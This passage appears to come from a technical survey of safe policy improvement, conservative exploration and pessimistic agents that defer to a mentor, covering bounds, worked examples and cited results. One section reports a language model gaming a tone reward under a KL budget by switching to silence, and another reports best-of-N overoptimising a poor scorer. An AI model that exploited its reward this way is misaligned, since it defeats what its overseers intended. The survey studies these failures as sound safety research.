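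A designer can use a guarantee on total performance to certify the whole policy before anyone uses it. The designer can also let the learner experiment while it operates, as long as its total reward stays close enough to the demonstrator's.

### Certifying a whole policy

The first method comes from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). The user chooses a minimum performance and an error rate δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded attempts to choose one candidate policy, then uses the other four fifths to calculate a lower bound on that candidate's performance. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise the existing policy stays in place.

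The estimate reweights the recorded attempts, as in the evaluation of hospital policies. Each attempt's weight is the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. If the new policy takes an action 90% of the time and the old one took it 50% of the time, one such step multiplies the weight by 1.8, and ten multiply it by about 357. A few attempts can therefore dominate the average, which makes a reliable lower bound hard to calculate.

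Thomas and colleagues compared three bounds. A concentration inequality makes no false assumptions but is very cautious. Its 95% bound was never wrong in 100,000 simulated trials on a similarly skewed distribution. Student's t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, and its error rate approached 5% only as the sample grew. A bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies, stayed near 5% throughout. The t-test and the bootstrap can exceed the stated error rate on some distributions, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use them "semi-safe".

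On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the version using the concentration inequality found an improvement with data from 900 attempts, or 400 when the search limited how far a candidate could move from the existing policy. Across the experiments, the bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 50 attempts. The permitted error rate was 5%, but errors occurred in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never on the other two tasks.

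The minimum in these experiments was an estimate of the existing policy's performance, but the test treated it as exact. If the estimate is too low, a slightly worse policy can pass. Testing the difference between the two policies avoids this.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee. The 2015 paper also describes a system that keeps collecting data and proposing new policies, and it gave 2δ as the upper bound on the probability of ever accepting a bad policy over k rounds. The correct bound is kδ, as Thomas (2017) acknowledged in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ at 5%, the bound is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, at which point it guarantees nothing.

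### Abstaining where good policies disagree

A candidate policy that departs from the demonstrated actions in many states is hard to certify, because every departure adds noise to the estimated gain. Suppose a new policy changes the treatment of half of all patients. A tenth of all patients gain 0.2 each, and the other changes make no difference, so the average gain is 0.02. If each changed treatment adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, a one-sided 95% test needs about 3,400 patients to detect the gain. If the policy changed treatment only for the tenth who benefit, the average gain would be the same and the test would need about 700 patients.

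Sawarni and colleagues look for such policies by letting the learner abstain. Their algorithm uses half of the training data to find the policy with the highest estimated value and all the policies whose estimates are nearly as high. For each of these, it builds a version that abstains wherever the policy disagrees with the one with the highest estimate. It then uses the other half of the data to choose which version to keep. The algorithm uses disagreement between good policies much as an ensemble uses disagreement between critics.

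A bonus p controls how often the learner abstains. Abstaining is scored as the value of a coin toss between treating and not treating, plus p. The better option beats a coin toss by half the treatment effect, so with p = 0.05, abstaining scores higher whenever the effect is smaller than 0.10 in either direction. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks at a rate of 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of records. But that result counts the bonus as reward, and patients don't receive it. Without the bonus, the proven rate is the ordinary 1/√n.

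For safe improvement, the baseline policy decides wherever the learner abstains. The algorithm builds candidates with bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, so the later ones tend to depart less. It tests them in that order on separate data and adopts the first whose gain over the baseline has a lower bound above zero. Running five tests, each at the 1% level, raises the number of patients needed in the example above from about 700 to about 1,400.

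Each simulated patient had five characteristics, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The treatment effect was 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so treatment helped half of the patients and harmed the other half. Sawarni and colleagues varied the noise, the gap between the baseline and the best policy, and the number of records (from 200 to 5,000). With 1,000 or more records, their method improved on the baseline more often, and by more, than either the methods of Thomas and colleagues or a version that tested one candidate without abstention.

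The simulations' rate of harmful adoptions was at most 5%, but the precision of that estimate depends on the number of repetitions, which the main text gives as 100 per setting and the appendix as 500. If the true rate were 5%, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points with 100 repetitions and 1.0 with 500. The simulations also used known treatment probabilities and a smooth effect, and hospital records may offer neither.

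### Drawing more than one answer from a language model

The same rule can determine how many answers a language model should generate. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N answers and a separate scoring model picks the one it rates highest. With N = 1, the user gets the model's ordinary answer, so a larger N is a larger departure from it. If the scoring model is imperfect, generating more answers gives it more chances to pick one it overrates.

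*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gain for each N from past answers whose quality is known. Its Safe Improvement rule calculates lower bounds on these gains that hold for all candidate values of N at once, chooses the N with the highest bound, and falls back to N = 1 if no bound is positive.

The test of the rule used 3,973 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one graded answer to each. The table shows results for one model, Qwen3.5-4B, with one scorer that made it worse and one that made it better. The figures are average gains in accuracy, in percentage points, with the share of harmful choices in brackets.

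| Estimate of the gain | Poor scorer, highest estimate | Poor scorer, Safe Improvement | Good scorer, highest estimate | Good scorer, Safe Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting only | −0.84 (77%) | 0.00 (1%) | 2.57 (0%) | 0.38 (0%) |
| Doubly robust | −0.82 (73%) | −0.19 (14%) | 2.91 (0%) | 2.23 (0%) |

Using the lower bound prevented most of the harm with the poor scorer, but it also sacrificed some of the gain available with the good scorer, and nearly all of that gain when the estimate used reweighting alone. Always drawing 256 answers would have gained 3.11 points with the good scorer and lost 1.50 with the poor one.

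The 14% reflects a limit of the proof, which covers only the case where the number of records grows indefinitely. Best-of-256 almost always returns an answer from the top few percent, but most recorded answers are worse. An answer that outscores 99% of the model's answers gets a weight of about 20, while one that outscores 90% gets almost none, so the 3,973 questions carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. For the poor scorer, the 95% intervals contained the true value of best-of-256 only 85% of the time.

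A lower bound also cannot correct a biased estimate. Schweisthal and colleagues tried a third estimator that uses a model's predicted rewards without checking them against the graded answers. Its intervals were extremely narrow and centred on the wrong value. With the poor scorer, it led to a harmful choice in every run, even under Safe Improvement.

### A running budget

Certification requires records that already include the alternative actions. A learner that can act may instead gather its own evidence, but it risks losing reward while doing so. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) limits that loss in bandit problems, where the learner repeatedly chooses among the same actions and its choices don't affect later situations. The paper's example is a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

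With μ₀ as the expected reward of the default action and α as the share the company is willing to lose, the total expected reward of the chosen actions must satisfy

total after t steps ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀, for every t

At each step, the algorithm picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, which favours actions whose rewards are uncertain. Before taking the action, it adds up lower bounds on the expected rewards of all its earlier actions and the new one. It takes the new action if this sum meets the requirement, and the default action otherwise.

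Suppose the default action is known to earn 0.50 and α is 0.1. The alternative is untried and average rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the lower bound on its average reward is 0.

| Step | Guaranteed total if the learner tries the alternative now | Required total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.45 | default |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | default |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.25 | default |
| 9 | 4.00 | 4.05 | default |
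| 10 | 4.50 | 4.50 | alternative |

Each default step earns 0.05 more than the requirement. After nine of them, the surplus is large enough that the learner can take a step that might earn nothing and still meet the total requirement. When the evidence is unclear, the learner therefore experiments if the surplus would cover the worst case and follows the default otherwise.

The condition holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the confidence intervals are valid. It applies to expected rewards, so actual revenue can still fall below 90% by chance.

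A simpler method takes the default action until the savings cover the largest possible loss from all later learning. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the total regret (the reward lost compared with always taking the best action), whereas mixing default steps with trials adds only a fixed amount to it.

### The trap of untried actions

The example also shows a weakness in rules that judge each action separately. A learner that departs only when the alternative's lower bound exceeds 0.50 will never try this alternative, because without a trial the interval stays wide and its lower bound stays at zero. The learner would follow the default forever even if the alternative were worth 0.80. This is the same problem as the critic's blind spot, except that here a deliberate safety rule causes it. An agent that can query a mentor can get further evidence, but only about the actions the mentor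 chooses.

The running budget avoids the trap by using reward already earned to offset possible losses from trials, but it can be slow. The learner has to build up reward for nine steps before each trial, so it tries the alternative at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on. If δ is 0.05 and the trials average 0.80, the lower bound from the simplest confidence interval that Wu and colleagues propose rises above zero only after 46 trials, at step 460. They also give a tighter interval that works better in practice.

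A stricter requirement brings the trap back. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the chosen action in every round to earn at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's reward, so extra reward from earlier rounds doesn't count. With α = 0.1, the untried action above would need a lower bound of 0.45 before its first trial. A learner that can blend actions can still make progress in a linear problem, where an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features. A blend of 90% baseline and 10% new action earns at least 90% of the baseline's reward as long as the new action's reward isn't negative, and the blend's outcome gives some evidence about the new action.

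### When an action changes what comes next

In a bandit problem, a bad trial lowers the reward on only one step. In reinforcement learning it can lower the reward on many, because the default policy continues from a worse state. Suppose a trial earns the usual 0.50, so a check on the immediate reward would approve it, but it jams a machine and the default policy earns only 0.10 on each of the next 20 steps. The total loss is 8, and the learner needs 160 default steps to accumulate that much margin at 0.05 per step.

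*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) therefore applies the budget to whole policies. Its algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data. It plans a new policy under the most favourable model, then checks the budget using pessimistic estimates of the rewards from that policy and all earlier ones. If the check fails, the baseline policy runs until the next check.

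They considered requiring the learner's actual rewards to keep up with the baseline's, but no algorithm could guarantee this, since even the best possible policy sometimes has bad luck. Their guarantee instead compares the expected rewards of the policies the learner ran with those of the baseline. It assumes that every policy eventually visits every state, so it doesn't cover settings where an action can do irreversible damage.

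The time a conservative algorithm spends on the baseline can grow with the square root of the total number of steps here, whereas in bandits it stays constant. In a simulated stock-control task, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. The conservative algorithm met the requirement throughout, while the same algorithm without the check often violated it during the first 15,000 steps.

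A model of the environment is hard to learn when states are continuous. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, avoid it by reweighting past attempts, much as Thomas and colleagues do, with a cap on the weights. After k attempts the condition is

sum of lower bounds on the k policies' returns ≥ (1 − α) · k · baseline's return

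This also makes the trap less severe. A new policy that often takes the same actions as earlier ones can have a lower bound well above zero before its first trial, so trying it uses less of the budget. The proof requires all the policies being considered to overlap in this way. If a policy relies on actions that no earlier one took, the past attempts provide no evidence about it.

### Exploring from a safe prior policy

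Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, deal with the trap by using optimism to decide what to try and pessimism to decide whether to allow it. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious "prior policy" trained in a simulator or on old records. Safety is kept separate from reward by giving each attempt a budget d for total cost, such as the cost of hitting obstacles.

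Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost if the learner takes the action and the prior policy then takes over. The forecast includes a penalty for uncertainty in the learned model. The learner acts if the total is below d, and otherwise the prior policy acts. Ignoring discounting, suppose d is 10, the cost so far is 4, the forecast before the penalty is 3, and the penalty is 5. The total is 12, so the prior policy acts. If more data later reduce the penalty to 2, the total falls to 9 and the learner may act.

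To collect those data, the learner plans optimistically. It plans in a simulated version of the task, where it earns a bonus for actions whose outcomes the model is unsure about. A simulated attempt ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would then earn. The learner therefore favours uncertain actions that still fit within the cost budget. As it tries them, the model improves, the penalty shrinks, and more actions become available.

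Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the budget in every attempt and performance approaches that of the best safe policy. In five simulated tasks where the prior policy had been trained under different dynamics, SOOPER always stayed within the budget and performed at least as well as every other method that did so. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward over five training runs without exceeding the budget.

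The check tests whether the prior policy can still keep the system safe after the learner's action. CHEQ, by contrast, handed over control only when its critics disagreed, which was sometimes too late. But SOOPER's proof assumes that the prior policy is at least as safe as the best safe policy from every state, which is a strong assumption for a controller that has never visited most of those states. The proof also needs a model whose stated uncertainty covers its true errors, and the practical version estimates that uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks.

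### What an average hides

A policy can pass any of these checks and still do serious harm in particular states. Suppose a new treatment policy raises the survival rate by 2 percentage points for 95% of patients and lowers it by 20 points for the other 5%. The average gain is 0.9 points. More data would make certification more likely, because the average does improve. Testing the smaller group separately could reveal the harm, if the designer knew to check it and the records included enough of its members. SPIBB's guarantee also concerns the overall return, though its count threshold blocks new uses of treatments with little data.

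A running budget allows losses to bunch together. In the website example, after 1,000 default steps the learner could take 111 steps in a row that earn nothing and still meet the 90% requirement. A company may accept that, but if each step were a patient, good results for earlier patients would be used to permit experiments on later ones. SOOPER's cost budget also limits only the expected total over an attempt, and Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states as an open problem.

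Estimates are also most likely to be wrong in rare states, because errors there barely affect a model's average accuracy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which a learner treats two states as the same because its current policy earns about the same in both. The learner then discovers an action that earns 2 in the common state but −2/ε in the rare one, which occurs with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, switching to the action everywhere gives an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2. The old policy hardly ever took this action in the rare state, so the learner's data contained almost no evidence of the loss.

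They limit how much each update can change the probability of any action in any state. With a limit of 20%, an action that the learner takes 1% of the time can rise to at most 1.2% in one update, and needs at least 22 updates to reach 50%. The learner collects new data along the way, so it may see bad outcomes in the rare state before the action becomes common. Delgrange and colleagues prove that such updates never lower the value of any state, which is a stronger guarantee than one about average value. But the proof assumes a finite number of states and exact knowledge of each action's advantage. If the learner keeps overestimating an action in a rare state, the limit delays the mistake but doesn't prevent it.

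## What do pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor guarantee?

A guarantee on average performance gives little protection against rare disasters, and testing on past records gives none against an action that nobody has tried. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent designed for this problem. The agent plans for the worst case that is plausible given its experience, and can ask a mentor to choose its next action. If it is pessimistic enough, it will very probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even though nobody has told it which events are bad. Nobody could run the full agent on a realistic task, but the paper's theorems show what such a guarantee requires.

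### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models. Each world-model is a complete hypothesis about the environment that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the next action and everything that has happened so far. The agent gives each world-model ν a prior weight w(ν) and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The setup does not require states to repeat or the environment to reset.

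A parameter β between 0 and 1 sets the degree of pessimism. At each step the agent ranks the world-models by their current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. It then follows the policy π with the highest worst-case value across this top set:

maximise over π: the minimum of V(π, ν) over all ν in the top set

Here V(π, ν) is the expected return of π if ν is true, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose there are four world-models and two plans:

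| World-model | Weight | Value of bold plan | Value of careful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With β = 0.85, the top set contains the first two models. The bold plan's worst value is 0.8 and the careful plan's is 0.6, so the agent chooses the bold plan. With β = 0.95, the third model joins the set. The bold plan's worst value falls to 0.1 and the careful plan's to 0.5, so the agent chooses the careful plan. An agent that averaged over all four models would choose the bold plan, because its average value is 0.83 and the careful plan's is 0.59.

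### When the agent defers

The agent also keeps a list of mentor-models, which are hypotheses about how the mentor chooses actions. At each step it draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, according to their current weights, and calculates X, the value of following that mentor in that world. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best plan, after adding a positive random number Z. It defers to the mentor if

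X > Y + Z, or Y = 0

Cohen and Hutter suggest drawing Z uniformly between 0 and 2. If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.3, the agent defers when Z is below 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. It follows its own plan the other three quarters of the time, even though the mentor looks much better. Since X cannot exceed 1, the chance of deferring stays below one half unless Y is zero.

The agent therefore does not defer by default. Uncertainty lowers Y and so makes a query more likely, but the random comparison exists mainly to help the agent learn. A pessimistic agent avoids experiments, so without a mentor it might never discover a better way to act. Its safety comes from worst-case planning and from the rule that it always defers to the mentor when Y = 0, which happens when every plan is worthless in at least one plausible world.

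### Matching the mentor in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes worth at least as much as the mentor's minus any chosen margin, however small. They assume that the agent's lists of possible environments and mentor policies include the true ones.

The proof relies on the fact that, as a Bayesian agent gathers evidence, the predictions of all the models in its top set converge to the truth about the consequences of what the agent actually does. Suppose the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by some fixed amount. The agent would keep deferring with at least some minimum probability, sometimes for many steps in a row. The top models' predictions would then also become accurate for the plan in which the mentor acts for k steps and the agent takes over again. If that plan were better than the agent's own, its worst-case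 value would be higher too, and the agent would already have chosen something at least as good. The mentor's advantage would therefore have to come from more than k steps ahead, whatever k is, but discounting makes the contribution of distant rewards too small for that. With γ = 0.98, for example, rewards more than 150 steps ahead contribute at most 5% of the largest possible value.

The probability of a query also goes to zero. Once the mentor no longer looks better than the agent's own plan, X rarely exceeds Y by much, and a gap of 0.02 leads to a query only 1% of the time. If we also assume that every real reward exceeds some positive minimum, Y equals 0 only finitely many times.

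Neither result includes a time bound, so the agent might take a million steps to match its mentor, or a trillion. The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation. If the agent wrecks its machine on the first day, it would still count as matching its mentor, because the mentor would also earn almost nothing from then on. Only the safety theorem addresses such mistakes.

### Respecting precedent

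In the safety theorem, an event E is any condition that a program with limited time and memory could check from the history and the next action, such as a robot arm reaching outside its cage. For each such event, the agent's list contains a world-model μ_E that matches the true environment μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, c_E = w(μ_E) / w(μ). Safe work by the arm inside the cage, however long it lasts, is therefore no evidence against μ_E. As long as μ_E is in the top set, any plan that would cause E now has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses a plan with a positive worst-case value, or defers to the mentor if it has none.

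The protection fails only if μ_E drops out of the top set, which cannot happen while its weight is above 1 − β. A run of misleading observations can reduce the weight of the true environment, and μ_E's weight falls with it. But the probability that the true environment's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c, for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying a stake by c. Combining these steps gives

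probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

This bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, unlike the performance results, which hold only in the limit. But the agent must be extremely pessimistic for the bound to be useful. Suppose the true environment starts with a weight of 0.01 and c_E is 0.001. For 99% assurance, 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in ten million. With β at 0.95, the formula gives a lower bound of −4,999 on the probability, which guarantees nothing.

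Even 0.001 may be too high for c_E. A common prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in the program that describes it, and under that prior 0.001 corresponds to an event that takes only about ten bits to specify. Each further bit halves the permitted 1 − β. But Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while before the agent takes over, which would usually raise the weight of the true environment and so the permitted 1 − β. If that weight rose to 0.5, the permitted 1 − β would be one in 200,000.

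The theorem is stated for one event at a time, but its proof covers many at once. The guarantee can fail only if there is a large fall in the weight of the true environment, and this condition is the same for every event. So with 99% probability, the agent in the example respects precedent for every event whose c_E is at least 0.001. It needs no correction for multiple tests, unlike a learner that tests each departure separately.

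As a corollary, the probability approaches 1, as β does, that the agent never takes an action the mentor would have no chance of taking, provided that a program within the same limits could check for such actions.

### Beating a mentor who flips coins

An agent this cautious does not necessarily end up copying its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. They prove that, for any value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. The mentor has often taken both actions, so the agent's caution does not stop it from preferring the better one.

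The same example shows a gap in the safety guarantee. Suppose an observer watches the choices, waiting to become 99% certain that the coin is biased towards heads. With the mentor alone this would probably never happen, but with the agent it happens with probability 1. The observer reaching that certainty is an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent should very probably not be the one to cause it. The two theorems are consistent only because the guarantee restricts who takes the final step. The agent can bring the observer close to 99% certainty, and then one of the mentor's own choices brings them the rest of the way. A harm that builds up gradually could happen in the same way.

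### What the guarantee costs

The guarantees assume that the true environment is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter can make this almost certain by including every environment that a computer could simulate, but then nobody can calculate the weights. If the list is short enough to calculate them, the assumption becomes doubtful.

The mentor may also cause harm, since the theorem does not rule out the mentor causing E. Once that happens, E has a precedent, so the agent may repeat it. Deferring is safe only if the mentor can cope with the situation at that moment, and this condition failed when CHEQ handed a skidding car back to its controller.

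The agent avoids harmless new actions as well as dangerous ones. If no one has ever tried a treatment, some plausible world-model predicts disaster from it, so the agent won't be the first to use it.

The pessimism needed for safety may also limit performance. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent could outperform people, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. That seems plausible, but at β = 0.99 the safety bound in the earlier example is still empty. An agent pessimistic enough for the bound to be useful could count only on patterns that are about 99.99999% certain, and it is much less clear how often people miss those.

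### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a simpler agent with stronger results. It maximises ordinary expected value rather than worst-case value. Its pessimism comes from its prior, which allows for rewards as low as −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long period of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose.

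The mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value is −1 or lower. Suppose a plan leads to a reward of −L forever with probability p, and otherwise to a reward of 1 forever. Its expected value is 1 − p(L + 1), so the mentor takes over once p reaches 2/(L + 1). This threshold is 2% when L = 99 and 0.2% when L = 999. The agent therefore defers only when the risk of disaster is too high, and otherwise acts even if the comparison with the mentor is close.

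The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times to learn, and it can have several mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over T steps, the number of steps from which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows little faster than T^(2/3). The 2020 agent has no such rate. For safety, they prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple, checkable event before a mentor has triggered it. Their bound doesn't depend on the environment's complexity, whereas the 2020 bound does, through w(μ).

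The share of time that mentors spend in control falls to zero, but slowly. At step t, the agent starts a period of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, a period that starts at step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the average gap before the next one is about 100 steps, so mentors act about 70% of the time before counting the safety override. This share falls to about 26% after a billion steps and 4% after a trillion.

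### An imitator that asks for help

The same kind of pessimism can apply to predictions of the demonstrator's behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that keeps a weighted list of demonstrator models. It takes a model seriously if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models that are at least as probable, itself included. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models assigns:

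| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 60% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Right | 40% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Ask the demonstrator | | | | 20% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 80%, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. The demonstrator is the default here, because any disagreement between the models creates some chance of deferring. If all three models agreed on 50% for each action, the imitator would never ask, because the randomness would come from the demonstrator's behaviour and more data would not remove it.

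If the true demonstrator is on the list with prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w it stays among the models that the imitator takes seriously. With w = 0.01, 99% assurance requires an α of one in ten thousand. This is a thousand times larger than the pessimistic agent's α of one in ten million, because the imitator doesn't need a separate model of disaster for each event. The two prior weights aren't directly comparable, though, since one is for a model of a person and the other is for a model of the world.

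The imitator also has a limit on queries that holds from the start. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, then

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ (number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / α³

If the sum of cubes is finite, the agent may still query the mentor infinitely many times, but the expected number of queries in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3).

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client quits if the pattern of recommendations becomes clearly wrong. The imitator started with 531,441 equally weighted models of the demonstrator and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The theorem's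 limit on the sum of cubes for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is far too large to explain why so few queries were enough.

A further theorem shows that events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator acted throughout remain unlikely under the imitator. The bound on their probability approaches zero as their probability under the demonstrator does. This covers dangerous events that the demonstrator nearly always avoids, whereas the 2020 precedent theorem covers only first occurrences. But the bound shrinks very slowly, so an event with a one-in-a-billion probability under the demonstrator could have a far higher bound under the imitator. The theorem also requires the environment to react to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

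### Why ordinary imitation is a weak restraint

A designer may want a learner that improves on the demonstrator while staying close to familiar behaviour. A common way to train language models for this is to reward good answers but limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base model that imitates human text. This divergence measures how much evidence the learner's actions give that they came from the learner instead of the base model.

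*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the limit can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator must assign some probability to actions that the demonstrator would never take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out. If it gives a disastrous action a probability of 1%, the learner can take that action with a divergence from the imitator of ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. The divergence from the demonstrator itself would be infinite. Simple patterns of behaviour add especially little divergence, because once the learner has started one, the imitator predicts that it will continue, so the later steps add almost nothing.

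Cohen and colleagues observed a mild version of this with the language model Mixtral. The learner played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the learner used much of it early to switch to saying nothing, which led the student to fall silent too. An automated judge preferred the base model's teaching 88.7% of the time, and 84.7% of the time when the budget was 10 nats. Ten nats is enough to commit to behaviour that the base model produces once in about 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often.

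The remedy is to measure divergence from the pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any model in its plausible set gives it. If the true demonstrator is in that set, this probability cannot exceed the demonstrator's own. The measured divergence is therefore at least as large as the divergence from the demonstrator, and it is infinite if the learner might take an action that the demonstrator never would. Suppose three models give the disastrous action probabilities of 3%, 1% and 0%. An imitator that averaged them equally would assign it 1.3%, and the learner could take the action within its divergence limit. The pessimistic imitator assigns it 0%, which rules the action out.

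When the models disagree widely, no policy may fit within the budget. The learner must then be able to decline to act and, ideally, ask for help. Nobody has tested this remedy, because the pessimistic imitator requires too much computation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate the set of plausible models, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

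### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

All the agents so far need a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and a way to calculate weights for those hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the weights with a measure of similarity between situations. In each round, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of its chosen actions' probabilities over T rounds. The learner never observes these probabilities and learns only by asking the mentor, who shows what they would do.

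The first result is that the task is impossible in general. If the learner asks on a shrinking share of rounds, there is always some environment in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner's chance of survival approaches zero as T grows. The proof represents situations as points on a line between 0 and 1 and divides the line into many sections, where the safe action in one section provides no information about the others. With 10,000 sections and few enough queries that most sections never contain one, the learner has to guess and is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess causes a catastrophe about once in 40,000 times. But over a million rounds this gives an expected 12.5 catastrophes, and the chance of avoiding them all is about four in a million.

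The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is not too complicated. (The precise conditions use standard measures from learning theory called VC dimension and Littlestone dimension.) Plaut and colleagues also assume local generalisation, which limits the harm from using the mentor's answer for a similar situation x′ in the current situation x:

| safety of the right action in x − safety of the mentor's x′ action in x | ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

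Their algorithm keeps weights on candidate policies, updates those weights by querying the mentor at random, and proposes an action from one of the policies. It takes the action only if it finds an earlier situation, within a set distance, where it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The random queries keep the number of wrong actions low, while the distance check limits the harm from each one. As T grows, the learner's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds with a query approaches zero.

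*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to tasks where actions have lasting consequences and the learner also has to earn reward. It compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, where each experiences the results of its own actions. An agent that wrecks its machine on the first day would fail this comparison, although it could pass the one in the 2020 theorem.

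Limiting the risk of catastrophe also limits the loss of reward. A learner with only a small total chance of ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone can lose at most the reward for all T steps if that happens. Plaut and colleagues prove that the total loss is at most about T + 1 times the bound on catastrophe from the simpler setting. Since that bound shrinks as T grows, the average loss per step approaches zero.

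The rates depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper and as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these are the shares of a million steps on which the learner may query:

| Dimensions | 2024 result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

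The 2025 paper's bound on lost reward grows at the same rate as its number of queries, so with ten dimensions and a million steps it allows an average loss of about half the largest possible reward. Reducing both this loss and the share of steps with a query to 10% would take 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are barely below linear when the number of dimensions is large, and suggest that starting from existing records could improve them.

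Plaut and colleagues list other obstacles to practical use. The algorithm needs an exact measure of how far the current state is from earlier ones, but detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably remains an open problem. It must also search a very large set of candidate policies. And because the learner never uses rewards, the method does nothing to make it better than its mentor. They contrast this with an earlier result by Vanessa Kosoy, in which the agent can eventually reach the best possible reward if its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses.

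### Compared with an ensemble lower bound

A lower bound on the difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's values is a more direct test of whether a particular departure is an improvement than any of these agents provides. It also takes far less computation, but critics trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

| Method | What happens when the evidence is unclear | What the proof establishes | Main condition |
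|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble lower bound | The demonstrator's action stands | Nothing by itself | The critics' spread has to reflect their errors |
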